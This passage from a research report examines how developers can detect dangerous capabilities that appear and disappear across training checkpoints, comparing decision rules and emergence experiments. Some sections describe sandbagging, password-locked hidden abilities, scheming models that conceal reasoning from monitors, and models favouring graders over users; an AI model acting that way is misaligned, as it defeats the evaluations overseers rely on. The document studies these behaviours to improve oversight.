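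These losses may be smaller in larger models. In the comparison before and after fine-tuning, four models with 32 billion parameters lost 6.1% to 7.3% of the questions on average, while models with 1.5 to 7 billion lost 8.2% to 16.0%. Li and Sreedhar found the pronoun rule early in training in every Pythia model they tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The smallest models later lost the most, and the collapse did not occur in models with 410 million parameters or more. Singh and colleagues saw no such trend with depth, but all their networks were tiny. It remains unclear whether the largest models lose dangerous capabilities during training, because even 32 billion parameters is small by the standards of leading developers and these tests cover mathematics, science and grammar.

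### Lost, hidden or never there

Suppose that in the worked example only checkpoints 6 and 7 had reached the threshold of 50, with scores of 55 and 57. The model may have lost the capability after checkpoint 7. It may still have the capability but no longer show it, because it has learned to refuse, answers in a form that the grader rejects, or underperforms on purpose. Or it may never have had the capability and scored above the threshold twice in a row by chance.

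When a test is short, a capability may seem to appear and then disappear by chance. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, tracks 54 checkpoints but treats only the overall trend as informative on its three 50-item tests.

To check whether the earlier scores were luck, a developer can reload checkpoint 7 and test it several times on new items. If it scores well below 50 on these, the earlier crossings were probably false. The developer can do this months later if it has kept the checkpoint.

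If checkpoint 7 passes the second test, finding out what happened afterwards requires better elicitation at a later checkpoint. The easiest measures are those already described, changing the answer format and testing a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside testers who could also read the models' reasoning, which helped them identify sandbagging.

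Brief fine-tuning is a stronger test. The developer trains the later checkpoint on a few examples of the task and sees whether the score returns. A quick recovery suggests that the ability was still there, but the examples may also have taught it from scratch. The developer therefore needs a comparison, such as giving the same fine-tuning to a checkpoint from well before the first crossing. If the later checkpoint recovers after 50 examples and the early one still fails after 5,000, the model had probably kept most of what it needed. The expected results are:

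| Explanation | Checkpoint 7 on new items | Later checkpoint after brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost the capability | High | Recovers about as slowly as the early checkpoint |
| The model has it but doesn't show it | High | Recovers much faster |
| The model never had it | Low | Recovers about as slowly as the early checkpoint |

In practice, the difference between a lost capability and a hidden one is a matter of degree. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the loss of in-context learning in a two-layer network. They took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced the second layer of each with the one from the end of training. Except in the earliest stage of training, the networks behaved as before, including those that could still learn in context. The second layer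 had therefore hardly changed when the ability disappeared, and was instead receiving different information from the first layer, which had changed.

A network in this state has lost the ability but kept about half of the mechanism, so it would presumably relearn the ability faster than a network that never had it.

Li and Sreedhar's results suggest a more thorough loss. As the pronoun rule collapsed, they found it harder and harder to tell from the model's internal state whether the name in the sentence was a girl's. They also added supporting examples back to the web text, at up to 450 times the level at which the rule survives naturally, and saw no recovery that passed their checks. That experiment changed the training text rather than briefly fine-tuning a collapsed checkpoint, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning would do.

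### Whether a transient capability matters

Outsiders can normally misuse only the released model, so a capability that disappeared during training adds nothing to the public's risk if the finished model really lacks it. On this view, a rule that ignores short-lived capabilities avoids unnecessary alarms.

The most obvious objection is theft, because someone who steals a company's saved checkpoints gets the capable one along with the rest. The experiment with answers from eight checkpoints suggests that a set of checkpoints can be more useful than the last one alone, at least to someone who can recognise a correct answer. A thief could also train the stolen weights further, and a test in the middle of training may understate how capable the model would become.

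*EvoLM* (2025) found evidence of the latter effect. It compared models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken after the same number of tokens in a 160-billion-token run. After identical fine-tuning, the checkpoints did consistently worse on mathematics. Training usually ends with a stage of progressively smaller adjustments to the weights, which the checkpoints had not yet gone through. A thief with enough computing power could run that stage on a stolen checkpoint.

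A model may also do harm before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Safety frameworks already cover some internal use. Staff use only a few of the checkpoints that a training run produces, so a transient capability matters for internal use only if one of those few has it. But if reinforcement learning gives a model tools and tasks to practise on, the model might attack other computers during training, even if it could do so only for a short period.

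A capability that appears and then disappears during training might persist in a larger version of the model, or in one trained with the same recipe and a different random seed. Later fine-tuning of the original model could also bring the capability back, particularly if much of the mechanism behind it is still in place.

A dangerous ability that exists only in an unused checkpoint is easy to deal with, because the developer can delete the checkpoint or move it to more secure storage instead of halting training. But the developer has to know which checkpoint is dangerous, and a rule that records crossings only when k occur in a row leaves no record of shorter sequences.

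### Apollo's proposal to assess whole training runs

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave a different reason for looking at intermediate checkpoints. Its July 2026 post, *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, argued that some warning signs may be visible only partway through training. Apollo wants independent evaluators to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data, and review how the developer responded to problems during training. These assessments could take place while training continues, so Apollo doesn't expect them to delay a release.

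The post is about scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend and conceals its intentions or abilities. A model that is just learning to manipulate its own training would probably have to spell out its reasoning in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. With practice it would need to write less, and training often penalises length. It would also sometimes be caught misbehaving, be penalised, and become more careful. Developers who found alarming reasoning might train the model on better-looking examples, which could remove the evidence without removing the cause.

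The post estimates a somewhat greater than 50% chance that scheming, if it arises, would be detectable at some point in post-training but much harder to detect in the final checkpoint. If that is right, a high score for scheming followed by low ones should make a developer more suspicious. A rule that requires two or three consecutive high scores (k=2 or k=3) would instead discount the high score, since each low score resets the counter.

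So far there is little direct evidence that these signs disappear. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues. If this tendency keeps growing, it should be easiest to see at the end of training. The July post mentions that, on one set of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 said it was being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did, perhaps because recognising a test had become so easy that the model could do it without putting it into words. But this compares two models rather than two stages of one training run.

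Apollo's argument also applies more to what a model tends to do than to what it can do. Apollo accepts that, in principle, only the deployed model matters. If an intermediate checkpoint often used slurs and the final model doesn't, the earlier behaviour is irrelevant, because anyone can confirm its absence by testing the final model. This reasoning fails when a property is hard to elicit from the final model but easier to find during training. Many dangerous capabilities are easy to elicit from the final model, provided that the elicitation methods are good.

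The post gives a few exceptions that concern capabilities. A developer could secretly train a model to hide an ability unless the user enters a password, and inspectors could find the password in the training data. Some finished models might be too dangerous to test at all, so evaluators would have to catch the problem at an earlier, weaker checkpoint. The post also includes as an exception the tests that developers already run on models without safety restrictions. It treats a model that sandbags of its own accord as a less certain case, because such a model may be no easier to catch mid-training than at the end.

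### Outside access to OpenAI's checkpoints

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that covered deception and sabotage and compared the finished model with pre-release checkpoints. On 16 November 2026, Apollo announced a broader pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors, look for such behaviour in tests and internal use, and ask whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

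According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the researchers will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and see results from reinforcement learning, including rewards and any available reasoning. But OpenAI has limited their access to agreed models, periods and claims. It may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though not simply because it is unfavourable. These limits matter especially for transient behaviour, because the researchers would miss any sign of it that appears outside the agreed period or between the selected checkpoints.

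METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misaligned behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the terms, which include sampling from relevant checkpoints of that run and reading records from the systems that monitor it. METR can set its own priorities within this scope. METR's assessment, like Apollo's pilot, is about how models behave, and neither group has said it will look for dangerous capabilities that appeared and then disappeared.

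Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, called the assessors' access to OpenAI very narrow in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Nightingale researchers also said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo plans to publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess.

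## What experiments on emergence timing show

To measure a rule's false alarms and delays, researchers need training runs in which a capability appears at a known point and others in which it can't appear at all. No public runs of either kind seem to exist for a dangerous capability. Researchers can produce both kinds with very small models and harmless abilities, and Howe did this most thoroughly in his July 2026 preprint on forecasting emergence. He did not compare rules that require different numbers of consecutive checkpoints, but his results help to separate the false alarms that requiring more checkpoints could remove from those it couldn't.

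### Induction heads and their precursor

Howe studied how networks learn to copy. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up again, a model that can copy will predict "Potter". Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do this with attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes an induction head as an attention head that attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and makes that token more likely to come next.

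A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it, so the position of "Potter" records that "Harry" preceded it. The induction head can then use that record to find the right place. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found the two strongest previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4, and two induction heads in layers 5 and 6.

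The induction head depends on the previous-token head, so the previous-token head should form first during training. Howe therefore used it as a precursor, an early sign that copying will emerge. A head's previous-token score is the average share of its attention that goes to the previous token.

### Forecasts for thirty networks

Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which passages repeat at varying distances. His first design used a fixed distance, which allowed a network to copy by position alone. Thirty of the networks had two layers and differed only in their random seeds.

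The other 15 could not learn to copy with an induction head. Ten trained on the same language without any repetition, so copying never helped. Five had only one layer, and an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Howe counted the ability as present once the copying advantage was at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations (k=2). The copying advantage measures how much better a network predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats. A nat is a unit of log probability, and an advantage of 2 nats makes the correct token about 7.4 times as likely on average. A single previous-token score of at least 0.10 in the first layer was enough to trigger the alarm.

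All 30 networks learned to copy, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before copying in every network, with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. Networks with earlier alarms also tended to learn earlier (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). A threshold on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the best threshold with hindsight. A signal can therefore predict the order in which networks learn and still leave little time to act.

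Waiting for the confirming evaluation probably shortened the warning very little here. The reported times suggest that evaluations came 25 steps apart, in which case the wait took up less than 3% of the median warning. In a training run with 40 evenly spaced checkpoints, a warning lasting the same 15% of the run would span only about six intervals, and requiring three precursor crossings would use up at least two of them.

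None of the 15 blocked networks raised an alarm. In those trained without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061. Howe had expected the precursor to form in these networks and cause false alarms. But in a language without repetition, the current token is enough to predict the next one, so looking one token further back does not improve the prediction.

Howe then fixed the whole forecast in advance, predicting that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast held for all ten new networks with a wider design and less repetition, and for nine of ten trained on a new version of the language. Six more blocked networks raised no alarms.

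The fixed interval worked partly because neither change affected the speed of learning much. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step's adjustment, the gap between alarm and ability grew by a factor of 2.27. Halving the amount of data per step increased it by a factor of 2.35. Across 80 networks, the alarm came at a fairly constant proportion of the way to the event, about 84%. Requiring k consecutive checkpoints has the same weakness as a fixed interval, because k checkpoints at a given spacing always cover the same number of steps. If a new training recipe halves the speed of learning, those steps cover less of the transition, and a value of k chosen for the old recipe may no longer be suitable.

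### A language built to mislead the precursor

Howe next tried to make his alarm fail. He built a second language in which the previous token affects which token is likely to come next, so looking back one token helps even when nothing repeats. He predicted that the precursor would form in every network, including those that could never learn to copy.

False alarms occurred in all ten blocked networks, between steps 650 and 4,400. Each time, the measurement correctly showed that the previous-token head had formed, but copying did not follow.

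A longer run length would probably not help. Once the head has formed, training on the language keeps reinforcing it, so its score should stay above the threshold. The false-crossing rate p is then close to 1, and so is p^k for any practical run length k. Waiting for ten crossings instead of one would only delay the false alarm by nine evaluations.

Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring an early rise in copying behaviour at the same evaluation. This second signal was unreliable alone too, giving brief false alarms in two of the ten networks that later learned to copy. The combination raised no alarms in the ten blocked networks, and its alarms in the other ten came in exactly the order in which those networks learned to copy. The median warning came 1,900 steps before copying appeared, almost twice the figure for the first language, but mainly because the networks learned more slowly.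 If the alarm again came 84% of the way to that point, copying appeared at around step 12,000.

Requiring a longer run of consecutive checkpoints might have filtered out the brief alarms, though Howe did not test this. The persistent alarms required a different kind of evidence. If a test has leaked, for example, a hands-on task that has never left the company might show whether the model has the capability, which ten more rounds of the same questions could not. However, a rule that combines both tests misses the capability if either test fails to elicit it.

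### How much a clean set of control runs proves

The combined alarm had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across both languages, and Howe calls its false-alarm rate "certified". The word is too strong for a sample of that size. If every blocked run has the same independent chance of a false alarm, then N runs without one are compatible with a chance as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/N), at 95% confidence:

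| Blocked runs without a false alarm | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |

A developer would therefore need 59 control runs, all without a false alarm, to show that a rule has a false alarm rate below 5%. That many runs are feasible for tiny networks but not for large ones. The result would also apply only to models that lack the capability for the same reasons as the controls, as the second language showed.

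The hardest test for a forecasting method is a control run that comes close to succeeding. Part of Howe's study uses 466 runs on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. In one set of these runs, some networks learned the relevant structure but never generalised. No forecasting method could keep false alarms at 5% in that set, because the unsuccessful networks showed more signs of progress than the successful ones did before they generalised. A model that has learned most of the steps of a dangerous task but can't complete it could cause the same problem.

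Other grokking studies found misleading signals in their controls. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that one signal, based on patterns in the weights, gave a false alarm in all five networks trained on random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that a curvature signal rose before networks generalised, but also reached 30 to 50 times its starting level in networks that never generalised.

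Choosing the best detector after seeing the results also risks picking one that did well by chance. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, only one of 63 combinations of signal, window and threshold gave early warning in all 15 successful networks with no false alarms in the five random-label controls. That combination compared the size of the training updates with their level over the first 5,000 steps. With a comparison period of 2,500 steps, the same signal gave false alarms in all five controls. The paper describes the result as exploratory, and with so many combinations, one could easily avoid false alarms in five controls by luck.

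Language models vary between training runs as well. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested alarms for damage during further training. The researchers set the thresholds on healthy runs from two seeds and tested them on a healthy run from a third, repeating this until each seed had been the test. The alarms caught every damaged run within 60 steps, but they also went off in all three healthy runs. Changing the baseline removed only one of the three false alarms.

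Howe's results have limits beyond the number of controls. He wrote the preprint alone and did the work on one consumer graphics card. He registered his predictions in his own public repository, not with a third party. The study covers one ability in two-layer networks, and earlier research had already identified that ability's precursor. Nobody knows of a comparable precursor for, say, the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The main experiments all used two consecutive evaluations, so they don't show whether one or three would have been better.

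### Searching backwards from the final checkpoint

Public language models give some support for the order Howe found. He checked seven sets of checkpoints from three model families, and the precursor never came after copying. In OLMo 2, the precursor had formed by 1 billion tokens, when copying was still absent, and copying had appeared by 21 billion. A developer who tested only at those two points would not have seen the precursor cross its threshold a second time until the model could already copy.

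Howe argues that public checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual seeds, because each configuration has only one training run. But the Pythia collection includes several seeds, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the June 2026 study mentioned earlier for its k=1 rule, used ten for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The spacing of the checkpoints is a larger obstacle. Howe found that copying appeared in all five of his Pythia models between 1.07 and about 2.1 billion tokens, or steps 512 and 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoints between those steps, so it can't show differences in timing within that interval.

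The June study counts a capability as having emerged only if the model's most likely next token is correct at the final checkpoint. If it is, the researchers look for the first checkpoint where it was correct. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, and has to supply the missing one.

This definition excludes transient capabilities. If a model solved the task for half of training and then lost the ability, the capability would count as never having emerged. That is reasonable for a study of what finished models can do, but a developer who wants to protect every saved checkpoint would need a different definition. This one also can't be applied during training, because it requires the final checkpoint.

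The researchers used binary search to avoid testing all 154 checkpoints. They tested a checkpoint in the middle, moved to the earlier half if it succeeded and to the later half if it failed, and repeated this until they found the first success, which takes about eight tests. The method assumes that a model never goes back to a wrong answer after its first correct one, and the researchers say they verified this for their tasks.

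The assumption fails in the worked example, where the scores cross the threshold at checkpoints 3, 6, 7 and 9 to 12. A search that starts at checkpoint 6, which crosses, moves earlier and ends at checkpoint 3. A search that starts at checkpoint 8, which doesn't cross, discards all earlier checkpoints and ends at checkpoint 9. The date of emergence then depends on where the search starts. A developer that wanted to save money by testing this way would already have to know that the capability doesn't come and go.

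In the June study, timing varied with the seed, and larger models learned earlier on average. All ten seeds solved the number task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller models never did. The study plots when each seed learned the task but doesn't give a numerical spread. In Howe's main experiment, where all 30 networks learned to copy, the slowest took 31% longer than the fastest.

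The June study dates emergence from a single question, because different questions of the same kind had different emergence dates. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, they recovered most of the improvement. The last checkpoint before success may therefore need only a small change to gain the capability.

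### Known losses that standard detectors missed

More sophisticated detection methods can't make up for a signal that measures the wrong thing. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, October 2026) tested three standard methods, including the cumulative-sum chart from factory quality control, on image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into numerical descriptions. A simulator generated the images from three known quantities, so Kakati could measure at every checkpoint how accurately a simple formula recovered those quantities from the encoder's description.

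In nine of ten networks with the default settings, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly while the training loss kept improving. Kakati followed eleven signals that can be measured without correct answers, such as the loss and measures of how evenly the descriptions vary. At every checkpoint after the decline, eight of the eleven had better values for the declining encoders than for the healthy ones.

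Kakati set the alarm thresholds on separate control runs and then tested the methods on 26 declines and 13 runs without one. An alarm was timely if it came within ten epochs of the onset in either direction, which was one checkpoint either side for most of training. These were the best results, chosen with hindsight:

| Signal | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Alarms in 13 runs without a decline |
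|---|---|---|
| Part of the training loss (SIGReg) | 9 | 2 |
| Spread of the description across directions (α-ReQ) | 9 | 5 |
| Estimated number of dimensions (TwoNN) | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| LiDAR with specially built image groups | 23 to 25 | 0 or 1 |

The overall training loss gave at most four timely alarms. LiDAR, a measure of how much the descriptions differ between groups of images, gave at most three in its normal form. The much better version in the last row came from mistakenly grouping images that shared one of the three quantities but differed in the other two. Building such groups requires knowing the quantities behind the images, so this version can't be used to monitor real training. The result does show that two of the three detection methods worked well once they had a signal that tracked the loss.

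Kakati's results concern small encoders losing an ability, and the signals are not capability scores, so the results provide little evidence about how often a consecutive-checkpoint rule would fail on a language model. But they are a second case in which persistence would have misled an observer, since most signals kept improving long after the encoders had got worse. A developer that replaced capability tests with an easier-to-run measure of training progress could see the same steady improvement.

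### Experiments that come close to comparing run lengths

No published experiment appears to vary the number of consecutive checkpoints needed to declare a capability in a language model. Researchers usually choose one value and keep it. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) required at least 98% accuracy at three consecutive evaluations. Xu calls this requirement essential at high learning rates, where accuracy can repeatedly cross the threshold, but doesn't report results for one or two evaluations. The values in use range at least from Howe's two to Rydel's ten, apparently by convention.

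The nearest comparison within training is in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), a study of two-layer networks that varied how much recent training a detector looks at. Each window length had three networks that generalised and three controls:

| Window length | Alarms in networks that generalised | Alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 3, median epoch 149 | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | 1 of 3, epoch 347 | 3 of 3 |
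| 20 | 3 of 3, median epoch 173 | 0 of 3 |
| 30 | 3 of 3, median epoch 180 | 0 of 3 |

Widening the window from 5 to 20 measurements removed every false alarm and delayed the correct alarms by 24 epochs. Widening it to 30 delayed them by another 7 epochs with no visible benefit. The run-length calculations predict this trade-off, but not the result at a window of 10, where the detector gave as many false alarms as at 5 and missed two of the three networks that generalised. The comparison is limited because a window combines all the measurements in it, whereas a run length counts crossings. Three controls are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Still, the results are a reason to test several settings instead of assuming that each small increase helps.

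Single threshold crossings can work well on larger models. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as giving risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared each checkpoint's internal state with the original model's. The monitor flagged a checkpoint when the predicted share of misaligned answers exceeded 6%.

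Across 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at or before the checkpoint where measured behaviour crossed the 6% threshold. The other 12 runs served as controls because their training data turned out to be harmless for these models.

These figures suggest what effect requiring a second crossing would have had. The 2.0% corresponds to about five safe checkpoints, so if all the figures describe the same version of the monitor, at most five of the 20 alarms came before the behaviour changed. The other 15 or more came at the checkpoint where it changed. Requiring two crossings would have delayed those alarms by one checkpoint, in runs with only 13 checkpoints, and removed at most five false flags. That looks like a poor trade for a monitor that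 Nghiem and colleagues intend as a trigger for a fuller test.

Some experiments count consecutive signals on language models, but not across checkpoints. The jailbreak study described earlier varied the streak length over successive prompts. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, examined a rule that waits for several consecutive flagged tokens while a model writes a single answer. They wanted to predict a failure in which the model repeats itself until it runs out of space. In both studies the model's weights stay fixed, so neither can show how scores fluctuate during training.

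De Negri and colleagues offer a useful way to score such a comparison. They set each monitor's threshold so that it gives false alarms on at most a chosen share of healthy answers, then compare the timing of its alarms with the known start of the loop. The usual measure covers only how well a monitor separates faulty answers from healthy ones. Even a rule that checked whether an answer had reached the length limit scored almost perfectly on it, although such a rule can never warn in advance because it fires only once the space has run out. Their better monitors typically gave their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on two of the three models, but after it had begun on the third.

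A first comparison of different values of k, the number of consecutive checkpoints required, could use existing data. Howe has released frequent measurements from 118 small language-model training runs, including blocked ones. For each k, the threshold should be reset to keep the false-alarm rate the same, as De Negri and colleagues do for their monitors. Copying appears so abruptly in these networks that k may hardly affect the date assigned to it. The brief false alarms from early copying behaviour would be more informative, because requiring more consecutive checkpoints is meant to remove them.

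## Other decision rules and how to choose among them

In the worked example, a developer who waits for three crossings in a row doesn't declare until checkpoint 11, because the score of 47 at checkpoint 8 resets the counter. Other rules treat that dip differently. With the same twelve scores and the same threshold of 50, they give these results:

| Rule | Checkpoint of declaration |
|---|---|
| Highest score so far is at least 50 | 3 |
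| Average of the last three scores is at least 50 | 7 |
| Three of the last four scores are at least 50 | 9 |
| Cumulative sum of points above 50 reaches 15 | 9 |
| Three crossings in a row | 11 |

An earlier declaration isn't necessarily a better one, because the rule may simply give more false alarms.

### Three of the last four

After each test, the developer counts the crossings among the last four checkpoints and declares when there are three. At checkpoint 8, the last four scores are 49, 55, 57 and 47, which include two crossings. At checkpoint 9 they are 55, 57, 47 and 58, which include three. The dip delays the declaration by one checkpoint instead of three.

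An m-out-of-n rule, which Schwartz studied for radar, requires only m of the last n readings to exceed a limit. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, applied it to factory alarms, which often wait for several consecutive readings beyond the limit. If an alarm needs ten readings in a row, one stray reading can delay it long after a fault begins, whereas eight out of ten is easier to reach. Adnan also found that the relaxed rule was less sensitive to changes in the threshold, which would help a developer who isn't sure where to set it.

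With independent scores and a detection rate of 0.8, switching from three in a row to three of four shortens the average wait from 4.8 checkpoints to 4.0. It also raises the chance of catching a capability that lasts four checkpoints from 61% to 82%. But if the false-crossing rate is 5%, the chance of a false alarm over 40 checkpoints rises from about 0.5% to 1.2%. Neither rule declares a capability that lasts only two checkpoints unless a false crossing happens nearby.

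*New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) cites a comparison of five such rules for factory control charts, in which the three-of-four rule was the most sensitive to small shifts. It also proposes a stricter version, in which the points between the crossings may fall below the limit but not below the process average. A developer could similarly set a floor of, say, 45, which would allow the 47 at checkpoint 8 but not a 20. A score of 20 between two scores of 57 probably means something went wrong with the test, so the developer should investigate it before continuing the count.

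The exact rule matters little when the signal is strong. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to detect hidden AI training from the electric current a chip draws. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive five-second windows looked suspicious. Rules from two of three to five of five all caught the same 188 episodes of hidden training, with at most six false alarms in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the detector flagged at least 99.9% of individual training windows, and a capability score near the threshold is much less reliable.

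### Averages and cumulative sums

A moving average takes into account how far each score lies from the threshold, which counting crossings ignores. After each test, the developer averages the last three scores and declares when the average reaches 50. In the example, the average is 49.3 at checkpoint 6 and 53.7 at checkpoint 7, so the developer declares at checkpoint 7, before the dip.

If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of three scores has an error with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. For a model with a true score of 55, the average of three given scores has a 96% chance of reaching a threshold of 50, while the chance that all three scores reach it is 60%. For a model with a true score of 45, the chances are 4% and 0.4%. At the same threshold, averaging therefore catches more real capabilities but gives more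 false alarms, so a developer who switches to averaging should probably raise the threshold.

A longer average is more accurate but slower. In one of Adnan's examples, with one reading per second, a two-reading average had false-alarm and missed-alarm rates of 7.9% each and an average delay of 1.3 seconds. Averaging eight readings reduced both rates to 0.3% and increased the delay to 3.1 seconds. One extreme score can also decide the result. Checkpoint scores of 38, 38 and 74 average 50, so they would meet a threshold of 50 even though two of the three are well below it.

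A cumulative sum keeps a running total of the points above the threshold and never lets it fall below zero:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + S(t) − 50).

The developer declares when C(t) reaches 15. The crossing at checkpoint 3 adds 2 points, which the low score at checkpoint 4 removes. The total then develops as follows:

| Checkpoint | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 49 | 55 | 57 | 47 | 58 |
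| Cumulative sum | 0 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 17 |

The dip at checkpoint 8 lowers the cumulative sum from 12 to 9 rather than resetting it to zero. How soon the developer declares depends on how far the scores exceed 50. The next table gives the average number of checkpoints until a declaration for models with different true scores, again with independent errors of 5 points. The figures for the cumulative sum are approximate.

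| True score | 45 | 50 | 55 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 296 | 14 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Three of the last four | 123 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Cumulative sum, alarm at 15 | 2,000 | 17 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

Compared with the three-in-a-row rule, the cumulative sum gives far fewer false alarms for the model at 45 and declares sooner for the models at 55 and 65. It is slower only for the model exactly at the threshold. If the errors cluster, all three rules will give false alarms more often than the table shows.

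A test on real signals supports the same conclusion. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) describes a system that recognises ships by small peculiarities in their radio transmissions and must detect unknown ones. With false alarms held at 5%, a cumulative sum caught 85.3% of unknown ships within 50 transmissions, while an alarm on the first suspicious transmission caught 65.9%. When the first-transmission alarm did catch a ship, it was faster, with a typical delay of 10.8 transmissions instead of 17.4. Across a wide range of settings, the cumulative sum's delay was close to the alarm level divided by the average evidence per transmission. By the same estimate, a model that scores 53 on average would take about five checkpoints to reach an alarm level of 15.

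Combining consecutive-point rules with a cumulative-sum chart seems to add little. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) re-examined cumulative-sum charts with extra rules for two consecutive points, or two of three, near the limit. It found no convincing reason to prefer these charts to the plain version.

The main drawback of a cumulative sum is that one inflated score can trigger the alarm by itself. A score of 65 from a leaked test would do so, while a count would treat it as one crossing. A developer can limit the damage by letting each checkpoint add at most, say, 8 points. The alarm level is also harder to explain than "three in a row", and it gives a company one more number to adjust.

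### Testing the same checkpoint again

All of these rules wait for later checkpoints. If the concern is sampling error, the developer can instead retest the checkpoint that crossed the threshold, using more items.

Suppose the regular test has 100 items, and any score of at least 50% leads to a second test of the same checkpoint on 400 new items. A model with a true success rate of 45% has about an 18% chance of reaching 50% on the first test and a 2.5% chance on the second. It passes both about 0.5% of the time, close to its 0.6% chance of reaching 50% on the regular test at three given checkpoints in a row. A model with a true success rate of 55% passes both tests 85% of the time, but reaches 50% at three given checkpoints in a row only 65% of the time. The retest protects against false alarms about as well as the three-checkpoint rule, detects more models that are above the threshold,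 and requires no further training.

The developer should judge the retest by its own result and not average it with the first score. The first score led to a retest because it was high, so it is more likely than usual to be an overestimate.

A retest can also use stronger elicitation. If checkpoint 3 reaches 60 with better tools, the model can do the tasks, whatever it scored before. However, that result doesn't belong in the regular series.

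Retesting only the checkpoints that score above the threshold corrects false alarms but not misses. In the example, the scores of 44 and 49 at checkpoints 4 and 5 may be low because of weak elicitation, and this rule would not detect that. A developer could also retest checkpoints that score just below the threshold and a few chosen at random.

### The highest score so far

The developer can also treat the highest score from any checkpoint as the capability of the whole training run. With a threshold of 50, the developer declares that the capability has emerged at checkpoint 3, as with k=1, and later low scores can't reverse the declaration.

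Using the highest score so far suits the protection of saved checkpoints, since a thief could pick the best one. But the highest of many noisy scores usually exceeds the model's true score. With a standard error of 5 points, a model whose true score stays at 40 will have a highest score of about 51, on average, over 40 checkpoints. Its chance of scoring 50 or more at least once is 21% over 10 checkpoints, 60% over 40 and 90% over 100. Keeping that chance to 5% over 40 checkpoints requires a threshold of 55.1, as in the earlier comparison of run lengths.

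*Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) found the same effect in simulated data, where a threshold that suited each stretch of data separately gave more false alarms over a scan of many stretches. A developer who wants to use the highest score should therefore either set the threshold for the whole training run or retest the best checkpoint on new items.

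### Where to direct the tests

The highest result is also the basis of a theoretical model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all tests on one scale of danger and take the most dangerous ability that any test has detected as a lower bound on what an AI system can do. How good the bound is depends on the detection rate r at each level of danger, which is higher where there are more or better tests. If r is constant and the true danger is d units above a threshold, the chance that the tests haven't yet detected the crossing is

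e^(−rd).

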